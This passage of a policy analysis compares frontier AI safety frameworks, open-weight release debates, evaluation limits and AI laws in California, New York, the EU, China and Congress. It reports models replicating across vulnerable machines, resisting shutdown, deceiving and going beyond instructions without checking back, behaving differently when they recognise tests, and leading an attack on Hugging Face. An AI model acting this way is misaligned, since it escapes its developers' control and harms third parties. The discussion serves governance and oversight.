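In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown with other causes. Its reasoning is that such a trend might continue steadily and not accelerate. But a company could then be relying on AI for most of its progress without crossing this part of the threshold. (The other part covers models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.)

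### Replication, weights and shutdown

The table compares the latest Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks described here with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | No longer a threshold | A research category, which doesn't hold up a release | A threshold in 2024, dropped in 2025 |
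| Security of weights | Promises to keep at least its existing protections; recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for the most dangerous models | Requires security controls, but doesn't use RAND's levels | Goes beyond SL2 for misuse risks |
| Resistance to shutdown | No separate threshold; partly covered by one for sabotage | Partly covered by a research category, undermining safeguards | Added in September 2025, now grouped with automated AI research |

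Anthropic made replication a threshold in 2023 while it worked out which threats mattered, according to its policy's change log. A year later it decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify stronger safeguards. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

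A developer about to publish a small model that might be able to spread between machines should test it for replication, even if the developer's framework doesn't require it, because the developer can't recall the model later. There is a reasonable case for dropping the test, since a copy does harm by doing something else, such as hacking, and companies test for that separately. But a small model could be good enough to spread among badly protected machines without being an exceptional hacker. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model spread across four deliberately vulnerable machines.

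Google DeepMind raised its security standard in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had already added the risk of a model resisting shutdown or modification to the framework. The April version groups misalignment with automated AI research, which makes some sense because an AI system that does much of a company's research has more chances to interfere with its overseers.

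Anthropic made the largest change of 2026, which mostly loosened its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do and a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

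Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it clearly has a significant lead. Such promises are weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. OpenAI similarly said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company's caution depends on what the others do, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

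Anthropic also tightened some of its procedures. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and disclose where it has removed information. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to demand an outside review. OpenAI kept its 2025 framework as the foundation and in May added a separate document about its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026).

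### Testing a model that others will change

Filters and account closures don't protect published weights, so a developer planning an open release has to estimate how dangerous the model could become if a capable person tried to misuse it.

OpenAI attempted this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. One version learned to work on biology problems with a web browser, and another learned to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment. The researchers then compared these versions with two kinds of existing model:

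- OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its High level in both areas. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3.
- Leading open-weight models from other developers. The altered gpt-oss was slightly ahead of them in some biology tests but didn't substantially advance what open models could do.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company said that three outside expert groups had reviewed the method and that it had adopted many of their recommendations.

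The design was a large improvement on testing only the finished model, because OpenAI can probably train models better than most attackers could. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence about what an ordinary criminal could have done with gpt-oss in 2025. It is weaker evidence about a well-funded state, which might have specialised data that OpenAI lacked, or about someone who runs the same weights in a much better harness in 2027.

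The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI's assessment of o3. If OpenAI underestimated o3, a model that scored lower could still be dangerous. The study covered only two areas, and biology questions are an imperfect substitute for testing practical laboratory work. A developer repeating the exercise today should at least add tests of self-replication, and should record how much computing power and expert time it used so that others can judge how hard it tried.

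### The dispute over publishing weights

Supporters of open release usually say that a developer should be judged on marginal risk. If a model only helps with things that people can already do using a search engine or a rival's model, withholding it protects nobody. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a series of questions:

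1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. How much does the open model add to the risk?
5. How easily could people defend against the addition?
6. What is uncertain or assumed?

They found that most earlier studies of misuse left some of these questions unanswered, often how much an open model adds to what people can already find. This is a good criticism of studies that show a model giving dangerous information but don't check whether the same information is in a library.

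The weakness of marginal risk as a rule for a whole industry is that the baseline moves. Suppose developers may publish any model that is at most 10% more dangerous than the worst one already available. After ten releases at that limit, the most dangerous public model could be

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as dangerous as the original, although every release passed. A developer can avoid this by comparing its model with a fixed baseline as well, such as what people could do without any AI.

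Releasing a model's weights has substantial benefits. Much of the research on tampering, backdoors and memorisation needed access to the weights, which a chat service does not give outsiders. Hugging Face also needed an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in. Open models let small companies build products without depending on a competitor, and they limit how much power a few developers can gather. A developer could give selected researchers private access to a closed model, but it would then control who could scrutinise the model.

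Opponents' main argument is that nobody can reverse a release. Withholding a model that turns out to be harmless for six months deprives the public of six months of benefits, whereas the harm from publishing a dangerous one can continue for as long as people keep copies. This favours waiting when the uncertainty is large and a few months of testing could reduce it. The argument is much weaker when a comparable model is already public, since waiting then prevents little harm.

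Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model all at once and withholding it. OpenAI used it for GPT-2 in 2019. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February, then larger ones, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. It looked for misuse between the stages and said it had found no strong evidence of any. A developer today could offer a model first to testers, then as a monitored service, and publish the weights only if neither stage reveals a serious problem.

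The stages of a release have to be long enough for the developer to learn from them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service less than two weeks before the date it had set for publishing the weights, which leaves little time to discover how people misuse the model and even less to fix the problems. Monitoring a service also can't show a developer what people will do after they fine-tune the weights, so staged release works best alongside a worst-case study like OpenAI's.

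### Two decisions to hold back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had been expected to improve most at working without human help. Deception and overstepping instructions do the most damage in that kind of work.

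OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The three tracked categories in its framework cover what a model can do, so a developer that tested only for those abilities could have approved the model. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over safety, at least when a replacement is close (it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November). But outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether OpenAI would have withheld it if a competitor had been about to overtake the company.

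In November, Anthropic decided to pause general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Such a pause can still allow releases to selected customers. Amodei also announced a six-week delay to training the next model. Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

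Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction but too small. The group's forecasters estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't include the effect of the release pause. Keeping a model with weak filters away from the public can prevent misuse immediately, even if the pace of research hardly changes.

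### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a company argues that its models are safe enough. On misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, the main argument is roughly that:

- the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly
- the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much harm
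- severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely
- monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. It had called the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR's reviewers mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with its argument. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that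 its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for judging a model safe matters more for the next model than for the ones under review. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm covertly, each improvement in its abilities weakens that argument. A company that relied on its safeguards instead could keep the same argument for longer, but it would need much better evidence that they work.

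The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but its right of veto means the public might never see a more critical one.

### What the tests can miss

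A test with no failures can still leave a lot of risk. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

at the usual 95% confidence level. If the public then made a million similar attempts, up to 30,000 of them could succeed. More attempts would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show what happens when someone uses a better prompt or harness.

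Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report, along with the possibility that abilities will change suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the companies' tests. Models that stop deceiving in tests may therefore still deceive in ordinary use.

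Tests also stop being useful once models score so highly that the tests can no longer measure improvement. The same security blogger reports that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Safeguards need repeated testing too, because even thorough tests of the model can miss gaps in them. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse.

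### Who decides, and how early

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve it. Everyone involved in these checks belongs to the company or its governing bodies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

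Anthropic's rules on outside review are partly circular. They require a full review only when the public report leaves out important evidence and covers a model that Anthropic itself has decided is past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic wrongly decides a model is below the threshold, they don't require the review that might catch the mistake, unless the trust asks for one.

The mistake is realistic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had much greater access this time, and Anthropic had invited the review without waiting for a threshold to require it. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic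 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

Tests before release can also come too late, because companies use their models internally first. On July 15, the date covered by Anthropic's August report, the company's most capable model was used only internally. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that the risks are significantly greater.

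The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that a separate compliance document from Anthropic has no binding rules on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's framework does cover misalignment during internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this a clear improvement on the previous version, but criticises the framework for rarely stating how sure the company must be that a safeguard works.

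According to Amodei's November essay, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable, as a small experiment with earlier checks. That is enough time for many automated tests but probably not for a thorough outside review. It would still make sense for every developer to run the main tests before giving its own agents tools and network access. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a test scheduled just before release would have missed it.

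## What do laws require before release?

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans, assess severe risks and report certain incidents. The European Union also requires risk assessments and incident reports, but not a published plan. None of the three requires developers to get a model approved before releasing it. For services offered to the public, China comes closest to requiring approval, and some members of the US Congress want an approval system too. Under the two state laws, a developer whose unreleased model is stolen usually doesn't have to report the theft unless someone gets hurt.

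### California's SB 53

The main American law in force is California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

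A common rule of thumb shows which models cross that line:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's experiment would fall under this rule only if its developer had trained it on over 600 trillion tokens. Developers usually train models of this size on tens of trillions, so the law leaves out some models that can already replicate under easy conditions.

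A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for those practices, such as one of RAND's security levels, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak security and following that description. But breaking a published promise violates the law, which makes the framework stronger than companies' earlier voluntary ones.

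By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Risks from internal use also count, and the developer sends summaries of its assessments of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

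Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the same office:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

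The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone has suffered harm. No reports suggest that the July break-in at Hugging Face injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents' conduct fitted the fourth kind, and whether it did is debatable.

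The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

The law also bars retaliation against employees who deal with these risks and report a specific and substantial danger or a violation. Its whistleblower section defines a weights incident more broadly, to include theft that causes property damage. This widens the group of employees who qualify for protection, but it doesn't oblige the company to report such a theft.

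### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 the Act was law but not yet in force.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law, including the computing and revenue thresholds, the duty to describe the security of unreleased weights and the four kinds of incident. The main differences are in how New York enforces it:

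| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
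| Registration | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years |

A company must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and people the state can contact, so it doesn't test whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which a large developer could easily afford.

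New York's new office can also consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It might use this power to require reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt. However, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections found in most of the other frameworks it examined. An employee who learned of an unreported theft would have less protection in New York than in California.

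### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the European duties would cover the model but neither state law would.

The provider of such a model, usually its developer, must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act's introduction lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks to consider. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

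The Act says little about how to meet these duties. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its chapter on safety and security includes:

- A security goal that names the attackers a developer's defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state.
- A register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, with encryption and strict limits on access.
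- Defences against insiders, and against models that try to exfiltrate themselves or sabotage the company.
- An assessment of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- A first report within five days if a serious security breach leads to the exfiltration of weights, even if the model exfiltrated itself.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, though the stolen copy could still expose personal data or trade secrets.

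Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, order it to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, a far stronger deterrent than the penalties in either American state.

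Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

Hardly anyone who removes a model's safeguards will cross the threshold. The 10,000-step attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models would have had to be roughly 600 times larger to reach it. The threshold exempts small businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it also exempts someone who spends $100 making a model dangerous and then publishes it. Other laws may cover what that person does with the model.

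### China and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this gives officials a say before launch. Much of the assessment concerns political content, illegal material and the sources of training data. The measures exclude research and development that the public can't use, so a laboratory that tests a replicating agent internally could fall outside them.

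China addresses loss of control mainly in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that future systems might acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and try to take control from people. A second version followed a year later. The framework shows companies what the authorities are worried about, but it isn't binding.

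In Britain, making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime, so a developer that checked whether its image model could produce them risked breaking the law. In November 2025 the government announced a change to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise developers and child protection groups to run these tests safely before release. The change wouldn't require testing, though the children's charity NSPCC argued that it should. Testers should also check altered versions of open-weight models.

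### Three proposals in Congress

No U.S. federal law sets comparable duties for frontier developers. Congress had three main proposals before it in early December 2026.

Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version of the oldest bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new under secretary in the Commerce Department who would license private organisations to check developers' work. After the Hugging Face break-in, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed to add language on containment, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without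 Obernolte's formal support.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

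| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | No licence, and no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Who evaluates the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |

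On liability, Hashim and colleagues single out the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If such a rule had applied in July, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI without a difficult argument over whether anyone intended the attack. Liability also gives developers a reason to fix risks that no regulator has thought of. It works badly for the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

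The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company deploys a model internally, so it could cover research models like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, the government could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency powers to stop a model would take effect almost immediately.

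The new proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is a large change from earlier in the year, when a draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have restricted state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

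The White House has acted without a new law. PYMNTS reports that the administration planned to expand voluntary government testing of advanced models before wide release. In October, the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A future administration could drop such arrangements much more easily than repeal a law.

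### A stolen and altered model

Suppose a large developer in California sells its models in New York and Europe and has signed the EU's Code. On March 1, 2027, its security staff find that someone has copied an unreleased model's weights to an outside server and altered the version on the company's own machines. Nobody has been hurt. The table gives the deadline for a first report in this case and in three worse ones.

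| What has happened | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copied and altered the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| The theft then leads to an injury | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days, counted from the theft |
| It has led to an injury, and another serious one is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 5 days, counted from the theft |
| The model copied itself by deceiving the company's monitoring, and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |

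In the first case, the company would report to the EU's AI Office by March 6, but wouldn't owe an incident report to either state. The 24-hour rules don't seem to apply because, read literally, they cover only critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights becomes one only when it results in death or injury. If the company knew that the thief was preparing an attack on a hospital, it should obviously warn someone, but the two state laws may not require it to.

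Even the European duty to report is uncertain. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it defines a serious incident in terms of harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights. The Code names weight exfiltration, so a signatory would be unwise not to report it, but a company that hadn't signed could argue that it didn't have to.

If the theft later leads to an injury, the reporting deadline depends on when the developer learns of the model's role. If it learned on May 12 that criminals had used the stolen model in an attack that hurt someone, it would have until May 15 to report this in New York and May 27 in California. But a thief who runs the model privately leaves few signs of which model was involved, so the developer might never learn that it had anything to report.

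Other duties apply from the start. Under both state laws, the company must keep following its published framework and can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the weights contain personal data, European data protection law may require a separate report within 72 hours. If the company's shares trade in the United States, it must disclose the theft within four business days of deciding that the theft is material to investors. None of these rules clearly requires the company to warn other developers, who might be the thief's next targets.

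The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have closed part of the gap. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill had a 72-hour deadline, and three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident required no harm. The simplest fix for the states would be to remove the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the clause on weights. Developers would then send more reports, but theft of a frontier model should be rare enough for an official to read them all.

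### Cost, secrecy and reach

Developers could object that these laws cost too much. This objection is fairly weak for the state laws, which exempt smaller companies from most duties. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were also already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The objection is stronger for approval systems, because a company may lose months waiting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for compulsory government testing in which a developer could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. If the testing agency lacked the capacity to meet its deadlines, developers could go ahead before testing was finished.

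The government might be able to afford its own testing teams because there are so few leading developers. If five companies each released ten models a year and one team needed three weeks per model, the government would need about three full-time teams. The SAFE AI Act proposes testing every internal model too, which would take many more teams. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, at this scale, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

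A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, so both state laws let developers redact what they publish. They also keep incident reports out of public records. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a security weakness or something embarrassing to the company. Developers must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires a regulator to routinely read the unredacted version, though it would be better if one did.

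Existing laws don't effectively ban open models. Defenders of these models worry that approval rules would, since no developer can promise how others will use the weights. Both states count publishing the weights as deployment, so the developer must provide the same risk summary as for a closed model, and the duty to describe weight security covers only unreleased weights. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. A licensing system could do more damage to open development if officials demanded controls that only a hosted service can provide. They could instead ask for a worst-case study like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and approve models that add little danger even after deliberate tampering.

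RAISE applies to foreign developers whose frontier models operate in New York, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or money in America. The EU has more influence over companies that want European customers. Neither New York nor the EU can do much about a foreign developer that posts its weights online and sells nothing. American rules still protect against theft from American companies, which hold many of the most capable unreleased models. Those rules give foreign rivals an advantage only if they delay releases by more than the added safety is worth.
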